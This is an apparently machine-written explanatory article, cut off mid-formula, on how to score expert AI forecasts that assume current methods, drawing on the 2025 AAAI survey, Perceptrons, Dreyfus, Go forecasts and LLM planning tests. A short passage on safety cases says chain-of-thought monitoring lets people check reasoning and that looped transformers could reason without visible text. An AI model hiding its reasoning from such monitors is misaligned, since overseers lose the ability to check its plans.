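# Updating expert judgments about AI that assume the current research paradigm

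## What is a judgment that depends on the current research paradigm?

Experts on artificial intelligence often say what AI can or cannot do "with current methods". Such a statement is a paradigm-conditional judgment, a claim its author makes only about systems built with the methods of the time. The paradigm is the architecture (the layout of the network), the training methods and the manner of use that the leading AI systems of a period share. Some of these judgments are about the limits of what AI will achieve, and others are reassurances that AI is safe. People can keep repeating both kinds long after developers have moved on to other methods.

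A well-known example comes from the report of the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Alongside the panel's work, the society surveyed the wider field and received 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 53% were in North America. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

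That percentage may be based on answers from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). News reports still presented the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents.

### The parts of the judgment

To check a claim like this later, a reader needs to know the property claimed, the systems covered, the condition, the time horizon and the confidence. The AAAI item is vague about nearly all of these.

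The condition is the part that specifies which methods the claim assumes. Here it was "current AI approaches", which readers interpreted differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* took it to mean large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and treated reasoning models as a separate and promising route. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. TechSpot took the phrase to mean adding computing power and data to existing models. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that current approaches all involve training "large feedforward circuits", networks through which information flows in one direction. A language model retrained to reason arguably still counts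 as a current approach on Russell's reading, but probably doesn't on the other two.

The word "current" became more ambiguous when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, while the panel was at work. One respondent could include reasoning models and another could leave them out. The panel's chapter on reasoning mentioned "so-called 'large reasoning models'" as a line of research on an open problem. The survey contains one clue to what respondents thought was missing. In it, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic, as older AI systems did. For someone who holds that view, the condition fails when developers add symbolic parts, while another round of neural network training has little effect on it.

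The systems a judgment covers are separate from the condition it assumes. The AAAI item covered future, larger descendants of the systems that existed in 2025, and its condition was that developers would only scale those systems up.

The claim also depends on a property, AGI, for which the field has no formal definition and no agreed test, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* pointed out. Within a year this had become a practical problem. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, writing that "The evidence is clear". Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) does not entail general intelligence. If experts can't agree whether the same generation of systems has reached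 AGI, they can't agree whether a claim that AGI won't arrive has been proved wrong.

The reported result has no date either. An older survey, by contrast, asked only about timing. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that in March 2016 the same society sent one question to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. The question gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Fellows could assume any methods when they answered, so no later change of method can excuse a wrong answer.

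"Unlikely" doesn't specify how confident respondents were, and 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. A respondent who put the chance at 5% and one who put it at 30% could both be in the 76%. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters and ask them for probabilities, arguing that these surveys mask the field's uncertainty and diversity. They cite the AAAI survey as an example of a different approach, which asks scientists to reflect on their own field. Their objection has some merit, but the AGI item is still a prediction, and leaving out the number makes it harder to check.

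### A ceiling, a reassurance and a stretched finding

Paradigm-conditional judgments come in three forms, which go wrong in different ways.

The AAAI result is a claimed ceiling, a judgment that current methods will not yield some ability. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a crisper version, saying that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The word "just" limits the claim to scaling alone. A headline writer could easily drop it, and LeCun would then seem to be talking about language models in general, including ones that developers have extended in ways he didn't rule out.

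A reassurance is a judgment that people need not worry about something because current models cannot do it. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) argues from the limitations of three families of modern AI that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI. Sublime concludes that any threat from the recent AI race lies in the limitations, uses and poor regulation of current models, and not in AGI. If later systems lose those limitations, this advice about what to worry about would no longer be supported, even though every observation behind it was correct when Sublime made it.

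In the remaining form, researchers report that a particular model fails at something, without making any claim about the future, and readers assume that later models will fail too. Bowman (2021) describes a clear example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could alter the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in ways that misled the best systems but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, and 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original and 69 and 77 on the altered versions, roughly halving the errors. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Jia and Liang's experiment predated modern pretraining, which was used in almost every language model that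 the 2020 paper's readers would have had in mind.

Bowman thought this would keep happening, because careful analysis takes time. He drew a random sample of ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and half looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could easily have used instead, reached 96%. A reader of such papers compares the successes of current systems with the failures of older ones, often without noticing.

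### "Paradigm" in Kuhn and in AI

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that, in his view, adherence to a paradigm drives science in its normal periods, and one function of a paradigm is to give scientists puzzles to solve. Kuhn used the term inconsistently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three senses, the broadest of which is a network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. Kuhn later renamed this sense the "disciplinary matrix".

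AI researchers use the word "paradigm" more freely, and at very different scales. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI counts three in the history of the field: explicit knowledge, learning in neural networks, and embodiment. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* lists several "paradigm changes" (the quotation marks are his) from that year alone. By the chapter's count, a 2015 forecast about neural networks still applies today, whereas by Karpathy's, a forecast may be out of date within a year. Defining a paradigm by architecture, training and manner of use puts the scale somewhere between these, though applying the definition still requires judgment.

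AI also differs from Kuhn's account in that new methods mostly add to earlier ones, whereas his revolutions replace one framework with another. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls pretraining "still the required foundation" for everything developers have since added. Two people can therefore honestly disagree about whether a new model belongs to the old paradigm.

### The changes of method

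Five changes matter most for judging older claims.

The first stage was scaled pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers get better results by enlarging the network, the text and the computing power together. Karpathy dates this stage to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, around 2020. The network is usually a transformer, an architecture Google scientists introduced in 2017. It passes text through a stack of layers that relate the words to one another.

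Around 2022 developers added training on human feedback. They train the model on examples of good answers, then ask people to compare the answers it produces, and use those comparisons to make it more likely to give answers people prefer. This stage turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning followed. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. In his review of the year, *2025*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes Karpathy's explanation that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they have worked it out. Willison (2025) traces this change to o1 and says that reasoning has since become a signature feature of models from nearly every major lab. According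 to Raschka, essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1.

Tool-using agents changed how people use models. A program gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop: the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In late 2024 the AAAI panel described an explosion of startups "hoping to commercialise such agents". Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, places the turning point for coding in November 2025. Karpathy put it a month later, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), where he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models, with more coherence and tenacity over long tasks. No single new technique marks the date, so it is hard to say exactly when an older claim stopped applying.

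Looped transformers change the architecture. An ordinary transformer sends each word through its layers once, so it can do more computation on a hard problem only by writing more text. A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each word, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Researchers also call this design recurrent depth.

### Why a failed condition makes a claim void

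Suppose a forecaster says in 2024 that developers will not reach AGI by 2035 if they only scale up existing methods, and that developers then adopt a new training method in 2027 and reach AGI in 2030. Refuting the forecast would require a case in which developers only scaled and still reached AGI by 2035, and no such case exists because they changed methods. The outcome doesn't confirm the forecast either, because scaling alone might also have produced AGI by then.

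The claim is void because its condition no longer holds, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes it. Bookmakers likewise void some bets and return the stakes when a horse doesn't start. The forecaster gave a value for P(AGI | only scaling) but none for P(AGI | new methods), and events after 2027 bear on the second quantity. In elementary logic, by contrast, any "if … then" statement with a false first half counts as true. Applied to forecasts, that rule would count the forecaster as right every time the methods changed, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whose judgment to trust.

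The limits of a judgment are easy to see when its condition is stated precisely. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepted the argument but noted that it supports no strong prediction about models that also learn from other data, such as images. Such a model's success or failure would not affect Bender and Koller's claim.

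"Current AI approaches" has no clear boundary, which makes the phrase easy to abuse. After any breakthrough, a defender of the claim can point to something new in the system and say that the condition had failed, so the claim is void. Writing the condition down in advance, in terms that outsiders can check, protects against this, and scoring claims as void depends on someone having done so.

The consequences of a claim becoming void depend on its form. When a ceiling becomes void, a forecasting question reopens. People who relied on a reassurance that becomes void lose a reason for treating a system as safe. They haven't learned that the system is dangerous, but they need new evidence before they can continue to treat it as safe.

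### Where reassurances do their work

Some reassurances appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind uses an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot cause a given harm because it lacks the capability. Assumptions about today's methods are premises in a safety case, and whoever writes one can state and monitor them like any other premise.

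The evidence for an inability argument comes largely from capability evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and measure how well it does. A failed task shows a lack of ability only if the testers made a serious effort to draw the ability out. This effort, called elicitation, may involve better prompts, more tools or additional training. An evaluation result is thus a finding about one model used in one way, and people can extend it to other models or uses without saying so, just as they can with the SQuAD result of 2017.

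Other reassurances depend on the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. The AAAI report described chain of thought as a prompting method that uses a series of prompts to break a question into smaller units. Reasoning models are now trained to write it without special prompting. People can read this text and check it for signs of a harmful plan. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can tell what it is doing from its reasoning or actions. A looped transformer could do part of its reasoning between one word and the next, without producing text for people to check.

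## When methods change, is the old claim refuted, confirmed or left untested?

Once the outcome is known, a judgment that assumes particular methods can be scored in one of four ways. The scorer first has to check whether that assumption held.

| Verdict | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Held | Contradicts the claim |
| Upheld | Held | Agrees with the claim, through a proof or at a deadline |
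| Void | Failed | Counts neither way |
| Undecidable | Too vague for anyone to tell whether it held | Each side can read it in its own favour |

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made a prediction in 1957 that was clearly refuted. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes him predicting that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In 1967 the best programs still played like amateurs, so weak play kept them from the title, not the rules. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon's prediction assumed nothing about how the computer would choose its moves, so no change in programming methods could have left it untested.

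Most claims are harder to score than this.

### A theorem and a hunch in *Perceptrons*

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. It first applies a set of small tests to the input, each of which returns 1 or 0. It then multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights and the threshold.

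The best-known thing such a network can't do is "exclusive or", or XOR: answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the network sees only the two inputs themselves, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. It then has to satisfy four requirements:

- Both inputs off, answer 0: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first on, answer 1: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on, answer 1: w₂ > θ
- Both on, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

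Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. Therefore no weights will work, regardless of training time or computer speed.

Adding one unit removes the obstacle. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, place a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. Its threshold is 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and produces 1 if the total exceeds 0.5.

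| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's definition of a perceptron lets it compute XOR if one of its first-stage tests is "both inputs are on". The popular summary, that perceptrons can't compute XOR, is true only if each first-stage test looks at a single input. Minsky and Papert wrote that "there is little to say about all perceptrons in general", and proved their theorems about particular families.

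In one family of perceptrons, each test sees only a small patch of a picture. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron in this family can tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. They drew a long, disconnected figure whose ends are too far apart for any test to see both. One change at the left end connects the figure, and another at the right end does too, but making both changes disconnects it again. To classify the figures correctly, each change alone must push the perceptron's total over the threshold. Both changes together then push the total even higher, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected, which is the same contradiction as in XOR.

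These theorems hold under their condition, and no later network could overturn them, because a network with trained hidden layers falls outside the families they cover.

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert turned to networks with several layers, but they had no theorem about them. Perceptrons without hidden units had a learning procedure guaranteed to find the right weights whenever such weights exist, but nobody had an equally powerful procedure for networks with hidden units. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile". They invited other researchers to explain or reject that judgment, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem.

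Rumelhart and colleagues answered with backpropagation. The procedure compares the network's output for an example with the correct one and sends the error backwards through the layers. To find a hidden unit's error, it adds up the errors of the units that the hidden unit feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own response. Every weight then changes a little in the direction that reduces the error. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and the training got stuck only twice. They also tried parity, which extends XOR to longer inputs. The correct answer is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. Their networks solved it for inputs of up to eight digits. With four inputs, one network needed 2,825 passes through the sixteen possible patterns.

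The networks learned a neat solution to parity. One hidden unit came on if at least one input was on, another if at least two were, and so on. Their weights to the output alternated between +1 and −1, so three active inputs gave 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and four gave 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism "was misplaced", though they conceded that their own procedure was not guaranteed to find a solution. Their evidence in 1986 was weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the problems were tiny and Minsky and Papert had warned in 1969 about small models that reach their limits as soon as they are scaled up. The later success of very large multilayer networks trained by backpropagation, including today's language models, refuted Minsky and Papert's pessimistic hunch.

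O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the hunch "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". He quotes the words about sterility but omits the invitation to reject them, which makes the hunch look more confident than it was. Still, he is right to criticize the hunch rather than the mathematics, which contains no error.

Other people treated the theorem about one kind of network as support for the guess about another. A 1988 study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the agency had largely abandoned neural networks of all kinds after the XOR result. Bernard Widrow, who had built such networks in the 1960s, thought the proofs were irrelevant to the more complicated systems his group was already using. Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* retells the episode as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. Someone who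 scored the two claims separately in 1970 would have marked the theorem as proven and the guess as open.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation comparing AI research to alchemy. He found that each branch of the field had quick early success and then stagnated. He thought this happened because digital computers lack three abilities that people have: keeping a mass of possibly relevant facts at the fringes of consciousness, telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity.

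His example of the first is betting on horses. A program can weigh age, jockey and past performance, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No one can list every such fact in advance. Language raises a different difficulty. A word's meaning depends on its context, which in turn depends on the meanings of the words in it. A program that must make each meaning exact before using it therefore faces a circular problem.

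Dreyfus concluded that programs would do well at rote association and simple formal tasks such as logic and noughts and crosses. He thought they would have only limited success at chess and Go, and would be unable to handle ordinary language or everyday problem solving. His 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, developed the argument and gave more emphasis to the body and to practical know-how that nobody can spell out as facts and rules.

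The favourite story of Dreyfus's opponents was about chess. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. According to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur in his book, which dated the remark about amateur play to 1965. A game in 1967 can't refute a claim about the programs of 1965, and a program can beat one rank amateur without playing good chess.

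His explanation of why the programs played badly, however, has consequences for later programs. A chess program has to evaluate positions, for instance by checking whether a piece is in danger. Danger depends on who is attacking, what an exchange would reveal and who is ahead, and some of those depend in turn on danger. He argued that a program must therefore either use crude definitions and play crudely, or refine them until it gets stuck in a loop and can't play at all.

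Chess programs succeeded in practice, which Dreyfus had not expected, although he had conceded that a machine could in principle calculate a finite game like chess to the end. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method that produced superhuman chess. The program builds a tree of moves and replies, prunes the bad branches, and scores the final positions by adding up the value of the pieces and of the squares they stand on. Dreyfus had called this sort of static definition crude, but with enough search it beat the world champion. These were digital computers following explicit rules, so the chess part of his claim is refuted on any reading of his condition.

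Whether Dreyfus's wider claim, about language and common sense, has held up depends on which methods he meant. His defenders think he meant symbolic AI, or programs built on explicit rules. Decades of work on such programs never produced one that could handle open-ended conversation. The systems that eventually could had learned from examples, and Dreyfus had said in 1965 that people usually learn these skills the same way, without rules. On this reading, his claim about symbolic methods has held up so far, and it doesn't apply to neural networks.

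The opposing reading relies on Dreyfus's wording, which repeatedly gives the condition as "digital computer". He wrote that progress on language would have to "await computers of an entirely different sort", and added in a footnote that machines capable of such tasks "could not be digital computers". He also dismissed the suggestion that parallel processing would help. Language models run on digital computers, and every step of their arithmetic is discrete and exact. If his condition was about the hardware, it was met and his claim was refuted.

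Papert attacked the argument within a few years. His draft reply, in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accuses Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments", and one of its headings is "Can the Behavior of Computers Be Formalized?" The two readings differ on that question. A neural network follows exact rules in its multiplication and addition, but nobody has written any rule for what its words mean. Dreyfus treated exact rules at one level as if they required exact rules at the other. He could have separated the two, since Rosenblatt had already simulated his perceptron on an ordinary digital computer in the 1950s.

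The paper's wording supports the critics, but its reasoning mostly supports the narrower claim about explicit rules. A judge would have to choose between what Dreyfus asserted and what his arguments could support, and Dreyfus specified nothing in advance that settles the choice. The wider claim therefore can't be decided, and people who are sure of either answer have usually first chosen a condition to judge it by.

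### The Go forecasts

The methods that worked for chess did not work well for Go. Schaeffer and colleagues report that players have about 40 possible moves at each turn in chess and more than 250 in Go, and that games last about 50 moves in chess and about 350 in Go. Go positions are also much harder to judge, because a stone's value depends on which groups of stones will survive many moves later.

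From around 2005, programmers avoided this problem with Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. If random play leads to a win 73% of the time after one move and only 54% after another, the program ranks the first move higher. It extends the most promising lines further and runs more random games from there. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had helped write one of the leading programs, explained that the best solution they had found was to skip evaluating positions altogether.

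Go programs improved quickly, then more slowly. In 2009 Fuego, a program by Schaeffer and colleagues, beat a top professional, Chou Chun-hsun, on a small board. By 2014 another program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a leading professional on the full board, but only with a head start of four stones. That year a reporter asked Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like to make predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave no date, but they believed that programs would eventually match the best human players if programmers kept refining them, "enhancing the power of randomness with a dash of knowledge".

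In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program the following January in *AlphaGo* and described Go as the one game that had so far thwarted AI research. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added deep neural networks. As Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* explains, "policy networks" selected a few moves worth considering and "value networks" evaluated the resulting positions. The networks had learned from human games and from thousands of games the program played against a modified version of itself.

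Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years" was about eight years too long, and it counts as wrong even though neural networks came in after he made it. He may have been extrapolating from tree search, the method he worked with, but he didn't make the forecast conditional on it. Someone who forecasts a date without specifying a method is implicitly forecasting any changes in method too. The error counts only mildly against him because his estimate was a loose guess.

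Schaeffer and colleagues named a method in their forecast, and the forecast is void because programs reached the top by a different one. It could hardly have been refuted anyway, because they gave no date, only "eventually".

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, wrote in 2007 that the best Go programs still couldn't beat good human players, but that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. He expected it to use brute-force search, as Deep Blue had. AlphaGo reached that strength on time, but by a different method. Hsu's date was right, but he based it on the belief that faster search would be enough, and AlphaGo's victory is not evidence that it would have been. His forecast was therefore left untested. People are less likely to notice this when a forecast appears to have succeeded than when it appears to have failed, because few people have a motive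 to challenge a success.

A void forecast may still contain a testable claim. It is still reasonable to ask whether tree search with only a little handwritten knowledge could ever beat a champion, and someone with enough computing power could try it, even though the forecast about how the field would get there has lapsed. A claim about a class of systems, like the theorems in *Perceptrons*, can be tested as long as someone is willing to build those systems, but a claim about what will happen if the field carries on as before can no longer be tested once the field has changed course.

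### Redrawing the condition afterwards

If a failed condition excuses a wrong forecast, forecasters have an incentive to look for one after the fact. Minsky and Papert's hunch shows how easy this would be. Backpropagation, the 1986 training procedure, uses the slope of each unit's response, so it needs units whose response rises smoothly. It can't train a perceptron's threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. A defender could therefore argue that the hunch was only about networks of threshold units, and that the claim is void because Rumelhart and colleagues changed the method. People have since had a similar argument about whether reasoning models count as language models.

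The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how to tell an honest revision from an evasion. In a 1970 essay, he described science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Making such adjustments is normal and acceptable. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already happened.

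Dreyfus used this vocabulary himself when he called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme in the 1992 edition of his book. The same test applies to his own side. Narrowing "digital computers can't understand language" to "explicit rules can't capture language" only after computers begin to cope with language would explain away a failure. But Dreyfus had made the narrower claim well before then, and with it he correctly predicted that rule-based systems would go on disappointing people. He deserves credit for that prediction from the date he made it, but it shouldn't count in favour of his broader 1965 claim.

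Narrowing a claim can also be right, as Lakatos showed with an example from mathematics. Euler's formula relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid as V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4. One response is to declare that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A better one is to return to the proof, which begins by removing a face and stretching the remaining surface out flat. This can't be done with the hollow cube, so the theorem is restricted to solids that pass this step, and the proof provides the reason for the restriction.

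Anyone who narrows a claim about AI after a surprising result should be able to point to the step in the original reasoning that the new system avoids. Dreyfus's argument from context can pass this test, because it assumed that someone must make meanings explicit before a computer can use them, and a network that learns from examples avoids that step. The defence of Minsky and Papert fails the test, because in the passage on sterility they wrote about "the multilayered machine" in general and attached no importance to abrupt thresholds.

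The check still leaves a good deal to judgment. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that Lakatos's standard sets no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, as neural networks did between 1969 and 1986, so it is never clearly irrational to keep pursuing one. That seems right as history, but it is little help to anyone who has to decide now whether to keep relying on a claim. The practical answer is to set the terms for judging the claim before the result is known.

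### What to write down beforehand

In 1968, David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the strongest program of the day. Settling the bet needed only a match and a deadline. Because Levy allowed his opponents to use any method, there was no condition about methods to dispute.

A claim that assumes a method has to specify that method, so that readers can tell which results test it. The Go forecast of 2014 might have read: "Before July 2024, a program that chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, with handwritten knowledge of the game and no trained neural network, will win a five-game match without handicap against a holder of a major international title." AlphaGo contains a trained neural network, so its 2016 win would have left this forecast open.

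After AlphaGo won, programmers had little reason to keep improving Go programs that didn't use neural networks. If no such program had won by 2024, the cause might have been the limits of the method or a lack of interest. The forecaster therefore also needs a stopping rule, for example that the forecast becomes void if no such program enters a major tournament for two years in a row.

A forecast that assumes current methods will continue should define those methods by things outsiders can observe. Outsiders can't reliably check whether a system uses "current approaches" or "a fundamentally new idea". It is better to list the systems that count as examples of the method at the time of writing, and the changes that would put a later system outside it. Developers now often keep their architectures and training methods secret, so the forecaster should also state what evidence will suffice if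 a developer publishes nothing. Otherwise a claim can become void without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

Neither the claimant nor the developer of the new system, who may want to advertise a breakthrough, should decide whether the old claim was refuted, confirmed or left untested. The claimant should name an independent person or panel at the start and agree to accept the ruling. If the claim's wording doesn't cover a case, the ruling could follow the practice of courts, which tend to read an ambiguous contract against the party who drafted it. A claimant then couldn't use a vague condition to escape a refutation. That would give people a reason to write carefully, although it would be harsh on someone like Dreyfus, who never agreed to such terms.

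Systems that combine old and new methods need their own rule, because developers usually add to old methods instead of replacing them. AlphaGo, for example, combined tree search from the old approach with neural networks from the new one. Almost every claim would lapse within months if any new component voided it, since every new system has something new in it, but a claim would almost never lapse if one remaining old component were enough to preserve it.

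A better rule is to take the new part out and run the test again. If the system still passes, the old methods were enough, and the result counts for or against the claim. If it fails, the claim is void for that system. AlphaGo's developers published comparisons of this kind, in which the complete program played better than versions without the networks or without the random games. The extra runs cost money, and when developers have trained the parts together, removing one can cripple the others, which makes the new part look more essential than it was. Anyone who expects this problem when making a claim should name a substitute test in advance, such as comparing the new system with the best one that lacks the new part and had a similar amount of computing power.

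## How have claims about the limits of language models fared?

Claims about language models are harder to score than the Go forecasts because developers kept the name "language model" while changing how they trained the systems. A critic who wrote about LLMs in 2023 usually meant models that start answering immediately. By 2025 the term often included models that write thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

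### Planning

In February 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University claimed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". An auto-regressive model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. The qualifier "by themselves" allowed for the system they recommended, in which a language model proposes plans and a separate program checks them.

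They argued partly from the fact that a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. They concluded that it must be recalling something similar from its training text rather than working the answer out. They addressed the obvious reply in a footnote, writing that anyone who thought of asking for intermediate steps, or of "training with step-by-step data", was "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training". Seven months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work in steps.

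The evidence came largely from *PlanBench* (2022), the group's own set of tests. In its Blocksworld problems, a model is given the starting and goal arrangements of some blocks and has to list the moves that lead from one to the other. The standard 600 problems use three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses the same problems but replaces the key words with unrelated ones. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reproduces the word list, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The replacements don't affect a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the words' meanings.

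GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and at best 4.3% of the disguised ones. Even with a glossary that translated the disguised words back, it solved only 10%. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, within a week of its release and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but 37.3% when random strings replaced the words. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports success rates of 94% on ordinary delivery problems and 52% on a disguised version.

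The new model, o1-preview, still had clear weaknesses. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed at least 20 steps. The testers also altered 100 problems so that no plan could work. The model identified 27 as unsolvable and invented a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with less than $2 for GPT-4. A conventional planner on a personal computer solved every solvable problem in the standard set, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

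Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with as many as 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Solved, ordinary wording | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
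| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The GPT-4.1 result is the most useful for judging the 2024 claim. OpenAI released the model in 2025, well after o1, but did not train it to reason at length. It failed every disguised problem, much as Kambhampati and colleagues would have expected. GPT-5, which did have that training, solved 152.

The disguise was imperfect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never recognised, the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved only from 141 to 134, so recognition can't explain most of its success. It trailed conventional planners badly in some domains. In Rovers, which involves planning for exploration vehicles, it solved 16 of 45 problems,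 while a planner called LAMA solved 34.

Any valid plan counted in those tests. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether a model could also find the shortest one. Their problems involve digging target blocks out of towers and stacking them. Removing a block that covers a target takes two actions, and so does placing each target after the first. If T is the set of targets and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the shortest plan therefore has this length:

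Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

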